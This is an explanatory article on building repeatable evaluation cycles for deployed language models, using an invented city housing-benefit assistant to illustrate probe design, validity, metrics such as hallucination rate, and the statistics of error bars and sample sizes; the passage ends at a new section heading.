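# Designing a repeatable evaluation cycle for deployed language models

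## What an evaluation cycle is and what its stages do

An evaluation cycle is a repeated, staged procedure for finding out how a deployed language model behaves. A team sets an objective, writes test inputs, runs them, scores the outputs, works out why some failed, reports the result, and then revises the system and the tests before starting again. Conventional software testing relies on each input producing one known output, an assumption that fails for language models. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, points out that the same prompt can produce different answers even at the setting meant to remove randomness, that two differently worded answers can both be right, and that providers update their models, sometimes without a new version number.

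In an invented example, a city runs an assistant on its website that answers residents' questions about housing benefit. For each question, the software retrieves a few passages from the city's published rules and sends them to a language model, which writes the reply. The assistant did well in tests before its launch. Since then, the council has amended a rule, the vendor has updated the model, and a staff member has reworded the assistant's instructions. The operator now needs to know whether the assistant still states the rules correctly, and whether it declines to answer and refers the resident to a caseworker when the rules don't cover the question.

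### One round, stage by stage

A round is one complete pass through the cycle. It begins with an objective, which defines what to measure in order to make a pending decision (keep the updated model, or go back to the old one). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a guide of July 2026 from public bodies in nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators to settle why they are testing, then what they are measuring, then whether the test measures it. The construct is the property they want to measure, such as factual reliability, which nobody can observe directly. Commey breaks "accurate" down into properties a team can check: the retrieved documents support every factual claim, dates and numbers match the source, and the system declines when its sources are insufficient. The city could adopt that list almost unchanged. It would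 also have to decide whether a needless refusal, which leaves a resident to make a phone call, is worse than a wrong answer, which may cost a resident a month's rent.

The team writes its probes from that definition. A probe here is one test input or scripted scenario (researchers who study models' internals use the same word for a kind of classifier). Some of the city's probes cover rules that exist, such as how soon a tenant must report that a partner has moved in. Others cover matters the rules don't mention, such as whether a mooring fee for a houseboat counts as rent. Each probe has a scoring rule, and together the probes form a versioned test suite. Commey recommends 50 to 200 cases, few enough to run after every change.

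The team should keep part of the suite, called the held-out set, unseen while it adjusts prompts and settings, so that the reported result does not come from probes it has already tuned against. As a starting point, the International Network suggests two to five items for exploration by hand, 70 to 80 percent for tuning, and 20 to 30 percent for the final result. In a hypothetical suite of 120 probes, that leaves only 24 to 36 for the final result. These proportions suit evaluators who try many prompts to find a model's best performance. The city is testing one existing configuration and tunes little, so it can hold back much more. The guide allows for this, describing the percentages in a footnote as a rule of thumb.

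The run uses the test suite and the protocol, which is the full set of choices about how to present the probes, run the model and score the outputs. It produces transcripts, which are complete records of the inputs and outputs. The International Network advises starting with small runs to catch bugs, and storing the model version, provider, code version and settings with every log. Repetition also matters. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the US standards institute, draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. The researchers ran each task five times and found that the same system frequently produced different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. If the city asks about the houseboat only once and the assistant declines, the city learns little about how the assistant will answer the next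 resident.

Scoring uses a rubric, a set of written criteria for which score an output earns, to turn transcripts into a score for each probe. A few lines of code can check whether a reply gives the right income limit. It is harder to score whether the assistant declines to answer, because it may admit that the rules do not cover houseboats and then guess anyway. Scoring such replies takes a human reader or a model judge, which is a language model that scores another model's outputs. The International Network wants evaluators to check such a judge against human scores on a representative sample. It also warns that automation favours whatever a machine can easily score. A hurried team could therefore measure how well the assistant states income limits but not whether it declines when it should.

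In the analysis stage, the team reads the failures, groups them by cause and estimates the uncertainty in the scores. Some apparent failures are faults in the test. The Princeton University researchers found grading errors in a customer-service benchmark that made systems look overconfident on tasks they had solved. Removing those errors raised almost all the scores for how well the systems predicted their own success. The city runs the same risk whenever the council amends a rule and nobody updates the answer key.

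The report then gives the decision-maker a claim no broader than the objective and the probes support. For example, the claim could be "correct on 85 of 90 questions about income and savings, with the March configuration" (invented figures), but not "reliable on housing benefit".

In the revision stage, the team uses the grouped failures to change the system, and usually the test suite, before the next round. Commey describes a case very close to the city's. A team edits a prompt to make a retrieval system more helpful, and the share of answers with proper citations falls. The team finds that the new wording led the model to answer confidently even when its sources gave little support. It adds an explicit instruction to decline, then reruns the whole suite in case the fix has broken something else. A regression is a behaviour that worked before a change and is worse after it. Scores from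 an old suite and a new one cannot be compared, so to detect regressions a team needs anchor probes, which are tests it keeps unchanged from round to round.

Real projects move back and forth between these stages, and debugging goes on throughout the run. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) therefore maps the elements of an evaluation without putting them in order. But a team should set its objective before it sees any results, because it could otherwise adjust its goals to fit the scores without anyone noticing, including the team itself. *PREP-Eval v1.0* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) asks teams to file their goals, design and plan in a time-stamped repository before collecting data, and to explain any later departure.

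### The object of the test and its timing

The city did not build its language model, and residents use the model as part of a larger system. That system also includes a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with every question), the search over the rules, any tools such as a benefit calculator, and the servers that run everything. The framework by Carro, Mester and colleagues separates a system's identity (its architecture, parameters, name and version) from its operational context (the means of access, settings, tools, computing budget and hardware). Both affect the answers. According to the International Network, different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one allows shorter inputs or stores the model's parameters at lower numerical precision to save memory.

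The city can therefore learn something about the model from a vendor's published score, but not much about the assistant. If the assistant quotes last year's savings limit, the model may have ignored the right passage or repeated an outdated one that the search supplied. A new model would not fix the second fault. Commey recommends testing retrieval and generation separately for this reason. It seems sensible for the city to score the whole assistant first, then test the parts wherever the whole fails.

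A cycle also differs from a benchmark. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as the content of a test (tasks, data, reference answers, metrics) and an evaluation harness as the software that runs it. A team can run a benchmark once and publish the score, but in a cycle each prompt edit or model update starts a new round, and the reasons for failures matter more than the total score. Because vendors may change a model without notice, it also helps to run rounds on a fixed schedule.

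A test suite run before release catches failures that somebody anticipated. Reviewing production conversations, the real exchanges between residents and the assistant, reveals unanticipated failures as well as drift, a change over time in the assistant's behaviour or in what people ask of it. Commey proposes logging the same checks before release and in production, and investigating when the results diverge. This works well for a check such as "the reply cites a passage", but less well for "the reply is correct", because a live question arrives without a reference answer and somebody who knows the rules has to supply one.

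### Published versions of the process

Several organisations and researchers have described the process for different readers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents a draft, NIST AI 800-2, that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation released on January 30, 2026. Comments closed on March 31, and the centre's list of updates showed no final version in early December 2026.

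The International Network's guide openly builds on the NIST draft. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) also reports that the American centre founded the network and hosted the December 2025 meeting that produced the members' preliminary consensus. Agreement between the two documents is therefore weaker support than agreement between independent documents would be.

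The other versions have separate origins. Zhao and colleagues derived their five stages from the documentation of 57 existing tools, so their version describes software rather than giving advice. Commey wrote for teams that build applications, and Carro, Burnell and colleagues wrote particularly for small and medium-sized teams.

| Version | Stages in order | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, AI 800-2 draft, January 2026 | Objectives and benchmarks (1.1 define objectives, 1.2 select benchmarks); implementation (2.1 protocol, 2.2 code, 2.3 run and track, 2.4 debug); results (3.1 statistical analysis, 3.2 share details and data, 3.3 report qualified claims) | Every method other than automated benchmarks; a stage for revising the system |
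| International Network, July 2026 | Define objectives; select evaluations; design protocol and draw out capabilities; write code; run and track; debug | Building new tests; interpreting results; tests of agents, of safeguards and of propensities; revision |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2026 | Provisioning (install, set up access); specification (load model, data and judges); execution; assessment; reporting | Choosing an objective; revision |
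| Commey, 2026 | Define; test; diagnose; fix | A separate reporting stage |
| Carro, Burnell and colleagues, PREP-Eval v1.0 | Goals; evaluation design; project plan and pre-registration; data collection; data analysis; conclusions and review | A standing schedule of repeats; further evaluation is one possible next step |

The International Network's guide leaves out two things the city needs. It doesn't cover how to write probes, which the city must do itself because no public benchmark contains its housing rules. It also excludes propensity, or how likely a system is to behave in a certain way, and whether the assistant declines when it should is largely a question of propensity. The guide still gives sound advice on running and recording tests once they exist. The NIST draft goes further than the guide on analysis and reporting, giving them a full stage. The Princeton University researchers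 criticize the NIST draft for concentrating on capability. They want the standard objectives to include consistency across repeated runs, robustness to rewording, awareness of likely failure, and the severity of errors. That seems right for a public service, since two equally accurate assistants can differ a good deal in the harm their mistakes do.

Commey's loop has the best outline for an operator because it is the only one of the five with a stage for repairing the system. PREP-Eval adds the discipline the loop lacks, including a review of the evaluation itself, and one of its worked examples is a customer-service agent. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a newer NIST draft, starts from whole systems and sets out a four-stage method for building assessments around an organisation's own objectives. The draft is open for comment until October 6, 2026.

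### What each kind of evidence can show

These documents rest mainly on experience and agreement. NIST says its draft is based on the centre's evaluations of advanced models with American AI organisations and on continuing measurement research. The city can learn from such guidance what experienced evaluators do and which mistakes they have learned to expect, but not how many wrong answers the cycle will keep from residents. Finding that out would require comparing similar operators with and without an evaluation cycle.

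Measurement theory and statistics answer narrower questions more firmly. Given stated assumptions, the city can use them to calculate how many probes it needs to detect a drop of a certain size, or to explain why a score on one construct is not evidence about another. It cannot use them to determine whether the probes resemble what tenants ask.

Controlled experiments can isolate a cause because the researcher changes one thing and holds the rest constant, but their conditions differ from the city's. Commey's experiment with prompt wording, for example, used two small models on a local machine. It gives the city good reason to retest after editing a prompt, though its results are a poor basis for predicting how much the city's scores will change.

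Observing a live model shows how it handles real questions from real residents. But the council's rules, the vendor's model and the mix of residents may all change in the same month, so observation alone can't show which change caused a fall in quality.

Published accounts of failures show that a particular gap can let a particular fault through, which is often enough reason to close it. They don't show how often this happens, because nobody publishes the faults that a cycle caught in time, and organisations choose which of the others to disclose. Surveys of practice show how common certain practices are among teams and tools, but not whether those practices help. Surveys are also limited by their method. Zhao and colleagues, for example, worked from problems that users had reported, so they could not count scoring errors that nobody had noticed.

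## Measurement theory and the step from objective to probes

The city has to decide whether to keep the vendor's updated model or go back to the old one. "Check that the assistant is reliable" is too vague an objective for this decision, because two people could read the same transcripts and disagree about whether the assistant had passed. Starting from the decision helps show which differences between the models matter. The International Network gives the example of software that screens job applicants. A firm that fears missing strong candidates should measure recall, the share of strong candidates the software lets through. A firm that wants to avoid interviewing weak candidates should measure precision, the share of candidates let through who are strong. The city mostly fears that residents will act on wrong answers, so a friendlier model that gives more wrong answers would be worse.

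### From a broad idea to a score

Social scientists have long measured constructs that people define in different ways, such as democracy and ideology. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a four-level framework that the political scientists Adcock and Collier published in 2001. The background concept is the whole range of meanings people attach to a term. The systematized concept is an explicit definition that connects the term to things people can observe. Measurement instruments are the procedures and materials that produce scores, such as annotation guidelines and scoring rules. The measurements are the scores themselves.

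In the city's case, the background concept is everything people mean by a "reliable" assistant. The legal officer means it states the law correctly. The head of the call centre means it doesn't tell people to phone when they don't need to, and a tenants' adviser means that two residents in the same position get the same answer.

To reach a systematized concept, the team has to choose among these meanings. It might decide that the assistant should state the rule in force when the published rules answer a question, and that when they don't, it should say so, offer no ruling of its own and refer the resident to a caseworker. The team then defines indicators, which are variables that record what a reader can see in each reply: whether it gives a ruling, whether that ruling matches the rule in force, and whether it refers the resident to a caseworker. The team also has to define how the indicators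 combine. A reply to a covered question passes if it gives the correct ruling, and a reply to an uncovered question passes if it gives no ruling and refers the resident to a caseworker. The team reports the two pass rates separately, in line with the International Network's advice on constructs with several components, because in a combined rate, better answers about income limits could hide an increase in guessing.

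So far the team has written no code and hired no scorers. Wallach and colleagues want this separation because it lets people without technical training join the debate over meaning. The tenants' adviser could point out that a correct rule is of little use if the reply leaves out the deadline for reporting a change, and the team could add an indicator for deadlines. The adviser would find that gap much harder to spot in the instructions to a model judge.

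The measurement instrument would consist of 120 probes, a dated answer key, a rubric with examples and counterexamples, two caseworkers to apply the rubric, and a script that counts the passes. A single measurement might be "probe 57, on the houseboat mooring fee: gave a ruling, referred to a caseworker, fail". The totals might be 71 passes on 80 covered questions and 29 on 40 uncovered ones (all figures are invented).

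When a score looks wrong, the levels help the team find the fault. If a reply meets the definition but the caseworkers still think it would mislead a resident, the definition needs revising. If the reply doesn't meet the definition but passes anyway, the fault is in the rubric or the scoring. Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to an instrument. Two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, give only broad definitions of a stereotype, so crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether, for instance, a factually true generalisation counts. *Position* supports the framework with argument and examples, but does not test whether teams that use it build better evaluations.

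### Construct validity and external validity

An evaluation has construct validity if it measures the concept it is supposed to measure, and external validity if its results also hold under real-world conditions. It can have either without the other.

Suppose the city's script passes any reply to an uncovered question that contains the words "contact a caseworker". If the updated model ends every reply with that phrase, it gets a perfect score for declining, even when it has invented a rule about houseboats. The test lacks construct validity because it checks for the phrase rather than whether the model declined, and drawing the probes from real residents would not fix that.

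Suppose the scoring is sound, but caseworkers wrote all the probes in complete sentences and official vocabulary. Residents write "bf moved in do i lose my money" and add the important detail two messages later. The suite correctly measures how the assistant handles well-formed questions, but the result may not carry over to the public. This is a failure of external validity, and the remedy is to use probes that resemble residents' messages.

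Wallach and colleagues list seven "lenses" for examining validity, several of which the city could turn into simple checks. It could compare the suite's scores with an experienced caseworker's independent judgement of the same replies (convergent validity). It could check that the scores don't simply follow something unrelated, such as the length of the reply (discriminant validity). Some mathematics benchmark scores have had this problem, correlating with how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data. The city could also check whether low scores on a topic predict later complaints about it (predictive validity). Evidence of validity applies to a particular context, so a suite that works for housing benefit would need new checks before the city used it for parking permits.

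### Metrics and thresholds

A metric is the formula that turns scored replies into a number. Carro, Mester and colleagues warn that evaluators who confuse a criterion with its metric can no longer ask whether the metric suits the criterion. Results from Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing firm, show how much the choice of metric matters.

Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual recall in which a model may decline to answer. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a second metric, the hallucination rate, as incorrect answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. This rate measures how often a model guesses when it cannot answer correctly. When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) explained that the net score adds one point for each correct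 answer, subtracts one for each incorrect answer and gives zero for declining.

The table uses late October figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The last column and the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 are calculated from the published numbers. If *a* is accuracy and *h* is the guessing rate, the share of wrong answers is *h*(1 − *a*) and the net score is *a* − *h*(1 − *a*). Solving the second formula for *a* gives Opus 5.5 an accuracy of (0.48 + 0.50) / 1.50, or about 65 percent.

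| Model | Accuracy | Guessing rate | Net score | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 48 | about 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 54 | about 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 46 | about 2 |

Opus 5.5 has the best accuracy, Carbon the best net score and Argon the lowest guessing rate. The net score treats a wrong answer as exactly as bad as a correct answer is good, but an operator can choose another penalty. On these figures, Opus 5.5 comes out ahead if a wrong answer costs less than about 0.6 of what a correct one is worth, Carbon wins between 0.6 and about 4, and Argon wins above that. A city that worries about lost rent might well put the penalty above 4. (It should not pick a model from this table, because its assistant works from retrieved passages and the test measures recall.)

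The guessing rate can also mislead on its own. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra at 59 percent, although only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate. Fable 5.2, with 79 percent accuracy and a net score of 67, gives about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. It guesses on more than half of the questions it cannot answer correctly, but there are fewer of these than for Opus 5.5, so it gives fewer wrong answers overall. The small model LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest guessing rates on the firm's list, but that does not show that it knows much. Artificial Analysis (2026) weights accuracy at 10 percent of its overall index and avoiding hallucination at 5 percent, which is also a judgement about what counts as good.

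With this many defensible metrics, the team should choose one when it sets its objective. At the same time, it should set the acceptance threshold, the score a system must reach before the operator will use it. Suppose the city had decided beforehand that the updated model must pass at least 36 of the 40 uncovered questions. It passes 29, so the city keeps the old model or repairs the new configuration. If nobody had set a threshold, somebody could call the update a success because the old model passed only 27. If the team can set the threshold after seeing the result, it can pass any update, and the city learns nothing from a pass.

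The city can use the cost of each kind of mistake to help choose the threshold. Assume that a wrong answer about savings costs a resident £200 on average and a needless referral costs £10 in lost time (invented figures). If the assistant is wrong with probability *p*, answering is better than referring only when 200*p* is less than 10, so the city should tolerate wrong answers on at most 5 percent of such questions. Where nobody can estimate the costs, the caseworkers' score on the same probes is a reasonable starting point. A threshold set in advance can still be bad, and the city may change it for the next round if it records why.

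### Where probes come from

Caseworkers can write a probe and its correct answer in a few minutes, and they know which exceptions people get wrong. They are also likely to remember disputed claims better than ordinary ones, and to use the rulebook's own words. That wording helps the assistant's search find the right passage, so the score may be too high. Using real questions from residents would correct the wording problem. But the city can't simply replay old conversations against the new model because, as Wallach and colleagues point out, what users type depends on what the system has just told them.

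Existing benchmarks save work and allow comparison with other systems, but they were built to measure a construct someone else chose. The International Network advises evaluators to inspect individual items by hand and to record whether a benchmark measures their intended construct directly, is only related to it, or predicts some outcome of interest. Evaluators should also check for saturation, where the leading models all score too highly to tell apart, and for contamination, where a model has trained on the questions. When Artificial Analysis revised its recall test in October 2026, it removed saturated questions and questions it had made public.

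A template keeps most of a question fixed and varies one part. The city could ask about savings just below, exactly at and just above the limit, and check whether the answer changes at the right point. Templates are good at isolating a cause, but fifty versions of one question make a suite look larger than it is, and a mistake in the template appears in all fifty.

Language models can also write the probes. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool from the AI developer Anthropic that does this in four stages. The user first supplies a "seed", a configuration file with a description of the behaviour to test, any example transcripts, and the choice of models and settings. For the city, the behaviour might be "gives a ruling on housing benefit that the supplied passages do not support".

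1. In the understanding stage, a model reads the description and examples and writes a fuller account of the behaviour and how it might arise.
2. In the ideation stage, a model invents scenarios to bring the behaviour out. Each specifies a situation, a simulated user, the system prompt and the surroundings. One might feature a tenant on a houseboat who insists that a neighbour already gets benefit for his mooring.
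3. In the rollout stage, a model plays the user and simulates the results of any tools, adapting to each reply. It stops at a maximum number of turns or when the behaviour appears.
4. In the judgment stage, a model judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour, and another model summarises the whole suite.

Bloom's main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. To test the tool, the researchers instructed models to show ten different quirks and compared each with the same model without the instruction, using 50 conversations per suite and three repetitions. Bloom distinguished the two models for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often as the instructed one. This is decent evidence of construct validity, although a model instructed to misbehave is easier to detect than one that has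 become slightly worse after an update.

The choice of generating model affects the result. When Gupta and colleagues had different models write political questions, GPT-5's were largely neutral, and adding charged examples to the seed pushed the questions towards both ends of the political spectrum. The model that plays the user also matters. For one quirk, a tendency to grow peppier during a conversation, the quirky and ordinary models differed by about 1 point on the 10-point scale when GPT-5 played the user and by about 6 points when other models did. The researchers therefore ask people to cite the seed with any Bloom results.

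Bloom would be of limited use to the city. Its developers consider it less suitable for checking objective correctness, which rules out most questions about income limits. It also normally writes the system prompt and simulates the tools, so it would test the vendor's model without the city's own search and instructions. Its scenarios are designed to provoke a behaviour, so the resulting rate does not estimate how often residents will encounter it. The city could still use the ideation stage to suggest questions not yet covered, and have a caseworker check each one.

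### Filling a coverage grid

A team needs to see what its probes leave out, whatever their source. A coverage grid has a cell to fill for each combination of topic, user type and failure type. The city might choose five topics, four user types (tenants, relatives helping them, landlords, and people writing in a second language) and three failure types, which makes 60 cells. This invented extract shows probes for tenants on three of the topics.

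| Topic | States an outdated rule | Guesses where no rule applies | Refers needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | How much can I save before I lose benefit? (The limit has just changed.) | Do my credits in an online game count as savings? | Does my daughter's own account count? (A rule covers children's accounts.) |
| Household | How soon must I report that my partner has moved in? | My ex sleeps here three nights a week during repairs to his flat. Is he in my household? | My lodger is also my cousin. Does that matter? (A rule covers relatives.) |
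| Rent | Which service charges count as rent? | Does my mooring fee count as rent? | I pay weekly, in cash. Does it still count? (A rule covers cash payments.) |

The team first crosses out combinations that make no sense, such as a landlord asking about a claimant's household as if it were his own. If this removes six of the 60 cells, two probes in each of the other 54 use 108 of the 120 probes. The remaining twelve can go to the cells where a mistake would be most serious, such as those on the amended rule. Caseworkers can fill the first column, templates can supply variants for other user types, and a model can propose candidates for the middle column, where people soon run out of ideas. A cell that nobody can fill should stay visibly empty, so that the final claim doesn't extend to it.

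An even grid helps find faults but gives a poor estimate of how often they occur, because it tests rare questions as often as common ones. In the invented results above, the assistant passed 100 of 120 probes, or 83 percent. It passed 29 of the 40 uncovered questions and 71 of the other 80 probes. If uncovered questions make up only 5 percent of what residents ask, the expected pass rate in use is 0.95 × 71/80 + 0.05 × 29/40, or about 88 percent, provided that the probes within each group resemble real questions. Wallach and colleagues would call this a matter of specifying the population. Ordinary use and deliberate attempts to trick the assistant are different populations, and the city should decide which one a score describes.

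### Behaviours that resist definition

One objection to defining a quality before measuring it is that people often recognise a bad reply before they can say what is wrong with it, and their criteria change as they read more outputs. A team that insists on a definition first may measure only what it could define at the start. This risk seems real for qualities like condescension or false reassurance.

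But a definition can be provisional if the team gives it a version number. Wallach and colleagues expect practical problems such as cost and feasibility to lead evaluators to revise the systematized concept. The International Network asks evaluators who refine a protocol to record what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results. The city might start with version 1.0 of "reliable", find replies that state the right rule but frighten people out of claiming, and add an indicator for this in version 1.1. Since it has kept the transcripts, it can rescore the old replies under the new definition. If it also changes the probes, it has to run the old model again, which is possible only if the vendor still offers it.

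The recall test shows why a score has to be reported with the test's version number. Most models score lower on version 1.1 than on version 1, which Artificial Analysis attributes to the removal of saturated questions, not to a decline in the models. A reader who saw only the two scores would conclude that the models had got worse.

Versioning helps less when people disagree about what the definition should be. The call centre may want every needless referral to count as a failure, while the tenants' adviser would accept many needless referrals to prevent one wrong answer. Reading more transcripts is unlikely to settle this disagreement. The city can report the result under both definitions until someone with the authority to choose between them does so, which should happen before the next round's results come in.

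## Statistics of sample size, repeated runs and reused tests

In the city's invented results, the updated model passed 29 of the 40 uncovered questions and the old model passed 27. A different 40 questions, or a second run of the same ones, might have reversed the order. Statistics can show how large a difference chance alone would produce, provided that the scores are correct. A model judge's errors need a separate correction.

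### The uncertainty in a pass rate

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar questions. Another draw would give another pass rate, and the standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For *n* independent probes with a pass rate of *p*, it is

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

The pass rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95 percent confidence interval. If the city repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 percent of such intervals would contain the true rate.

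For 29 passes out of 40, the standard error is 7.1 percentage points and the interval runs from about 59 to 86 percent. The city's threshold of 36 passes, or 90 percent, is above that range, so the model is unlikely to have failed by chance. The 71 passes on 80 covered questions give a narrower interval, from about 82 to 96 percent. Halving the standard error takes four times as many probes.

### Related probes and repeated runs

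The formula assumes that each probe adds independent evidence. Five variants of one question about savings do not, because an assistant that misreads the rule will probably fail all five. Miller's correction treats such variants as a cluster. For every pair of probes in the same cluster, it multiplies their deviations from the average score. It sums these products, counting each pair twice, then divides by *n*² and adds the result to the squared standard error. If related probes tend to pass or fail together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows.

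Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that the correction tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. It multiplied the standard error by 1.9 on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages, but by only 1.1 on RACE-H, another reading test. If the city built its 120 probes from 24 templates with five variants each, and scores within a template had a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the mean score would be 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large as with independent probes, and the suite would be about as informative as 40 independent probes.

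Repeated runs reduce another part of the uncertainty. Each probe has its own long-run pass rate, the share of runs it would pass if the city asked it endlessly. Miller splits the variance of the average score into the variation of these rates across probes, *V*, and the average variation between runs of the same probe, *W*. With *K* runs of each probe, the variance is

( *V* + *W*/*K* ) / *n*

Two extreme cases give the same 72.5 percent pass rate. In one, the assistant always passes 29 of the 40 uncovered questions and always fails the other 11. Repeating the questions adds nothing, and the team should look at what the 11 failures have in common. In the other, the assistant passes each question 72.5 percent of the time. Repetition then steadily improves the estimate, and the problem is inconsistency, since two residents who ask the same question can get different answers.

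Most systems fall between the two. If the probes' pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, as Miller assumes, running each probe twice cuts the variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. More runs can never cut it by more than two-thirds, so after a few repeats the city would do better to write new probes. It should also average the runs into one score per probe before computing the standard error, because forty probes run five times each are not 200 independent observations.

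Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, can reduce run-to-run variation. Miller advises against doing this unless the operator will also use the lower setting. In one of his examples, a true-or-false test, a temperature of zero makes every probe either certain to pass or certain to fail, which triples the part of the variance that repetition cannot reduce.

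### How many probes a comparison needs

Suppose the old version passes 80 percent of all the questions residents might ask and the updated version passes 77 percent. The city wants an 80 percent chance of detecting this drop (80 percent power) and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. These two requirements correspond to 0.84 and 1.96 standard errors. The number of probes needed is the square of their sum (about 7.85) times the variance of the difference for a single probe, divided by the square of the drop.

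If each version gets different probes, the variances of the two versions add up to 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23, or 0.337. The city needs 7.85 × 0.337 / 0.03², which is about 2,940 probes per version.

If both versions get the same probes, the difficulty of each probe largely cancels out, and only probes whose outcome changes contribute to the variance. Suppose 10 percent of outcomes change, with 6.5 percent going from pass to fail and 3.5 percent from fail to pass. The variance is then 0.10 − 0.03², or 0.0991, and about 860 probes are enough. Miller calls the gain from pairing "free", since the team only has to keep each probe's score as well as the total.

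The 10 percent is an assumption, and the city can check it by running the old version twice, since some of an erratic assistant's outcomes change even without an update. If 20 percent of outcomes changed, the city would need about 1,740 probes. Averaging several runs of each probe reduces that number. In Miller's example with 198 questions, raising the runs per question from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to about 7.5.

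If the city pairs results from 120 independent probes and 10 percent of outcomes change, it can reliably detect a fall of about 8 points. With 200 probes, the top of the range Commey recommends, it can detect a fall of about 6. A suite of this size will catch a seriously harmful prompt edit but may well miss a fall of 3 points, so the city shouldn't report "no significant change" as "no change".

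The same method works for comparing the two models' results on the uncovered questions. Suppose four probes went from fail to pass with the update and two went from pass to fail. If the update made no difference, each changed probe would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Six tosses split 4–2 or more unevenly about 69 percent of the time, so the update's lead of two passes is very weak evidence of improvement.

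Significance tests assess rates, though. If the updated model repeatedly gives last year's savings limit as the current one, the team has found a fault it can fix, regardless of how the average score changed.

### Failures too rare to appear

Suppose the assistant never tells a resident to stop paying rent in any of the 120 probes. The standard error formula then gives zero, even though the city can't be certain that this never happens. A better calculation uses the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent probes, which is (1 − *f*)ⁿ if the true failure rate is *f*. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for *f* gives an upper 95 percent bound on the failure rate of about 3/*n*, known as the rule of three.

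For 120 clean probes, the bound is 2.5 percent. If the assistant handles 2,000 conversations a month (an invented figure), the result is compatible with as many as 50 such failures a month. Lowering the bound to one in 1,000 would take 3,000 probes with no failures. A single failure would raise it to about 4.7/3,000, or 0.16 percent. Clustering also raises the bound. If the 120 probes come from 24 templates whose variants always pass or fail together, the bound is 3/24, or 12.5 percent.

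The rule also assumes that the probes are a random sample of the conversations the city cares about. A team looking for dangerous advice would do better to write probes designed to provoke it, but finding none with those probes gives no bound on the rate in ordinary use.

### A benchmark and the questions it stands for

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the questions that could have been in it. If the city only wants to know how the assistant handles these 120 probes, the only source of uncertainty is variation between runs. If it also wants to know how the assistant handles similar probes, it has to allow for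 chance in which probes it wrote.

Many evaluators report one number without specifying whether it is benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the benchmark, or generalized accuracy, which covers the wider set of questions they represent. The usual method estimates the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by √*n*. According to NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the work, the resulting interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark while the evidence is too weak to say that they differ on the wider set.

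Keller and colleagues propose estimating generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, a standard tool in other fields. In a simple version, each AI model has an ability *a*, each question has a difficulty *b*, and the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are *a* − *b*. A model with an ability of 2 would answer a question of difficulty 1 correctly about 73 percent of the time, and one of difficulty −1 about 95 percent of the time. The statistical model is "mixed" because it estimates a fixed ability for each AI model but treats the difficulties as random draws from a distribution. Generalized accuracy is the predicted success rate averaged over that whole distribution, including difficulties that no question in the benchmark has.

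The researchers applied the method to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averaging, but with narrower confidence intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, which evaluators can only partly check with this method.

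The method also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged about 83 percent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on word problems about simple tables and the other on whether arguments are logically valid. Results on the table task were more consistent from run to run than those on the logic task, but varied more between questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the models found the questions. The city shouldn't assume that the questions its caseworkers find hardest are the ones the assistant is likely to get wrong.

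With two versions and 120 probes, the city has too little data to gain much from a mixed model, and a paired comparison is easier to explain to a council. Distinguishing between the two accuracies is more useful. The city selected its coverage grid deliberately, not at random, so even a correct interval for "similar questions" describes only questions like those in the grid. The city still has to reweight the results to match what residents ask.

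### Choosing the best of many versions

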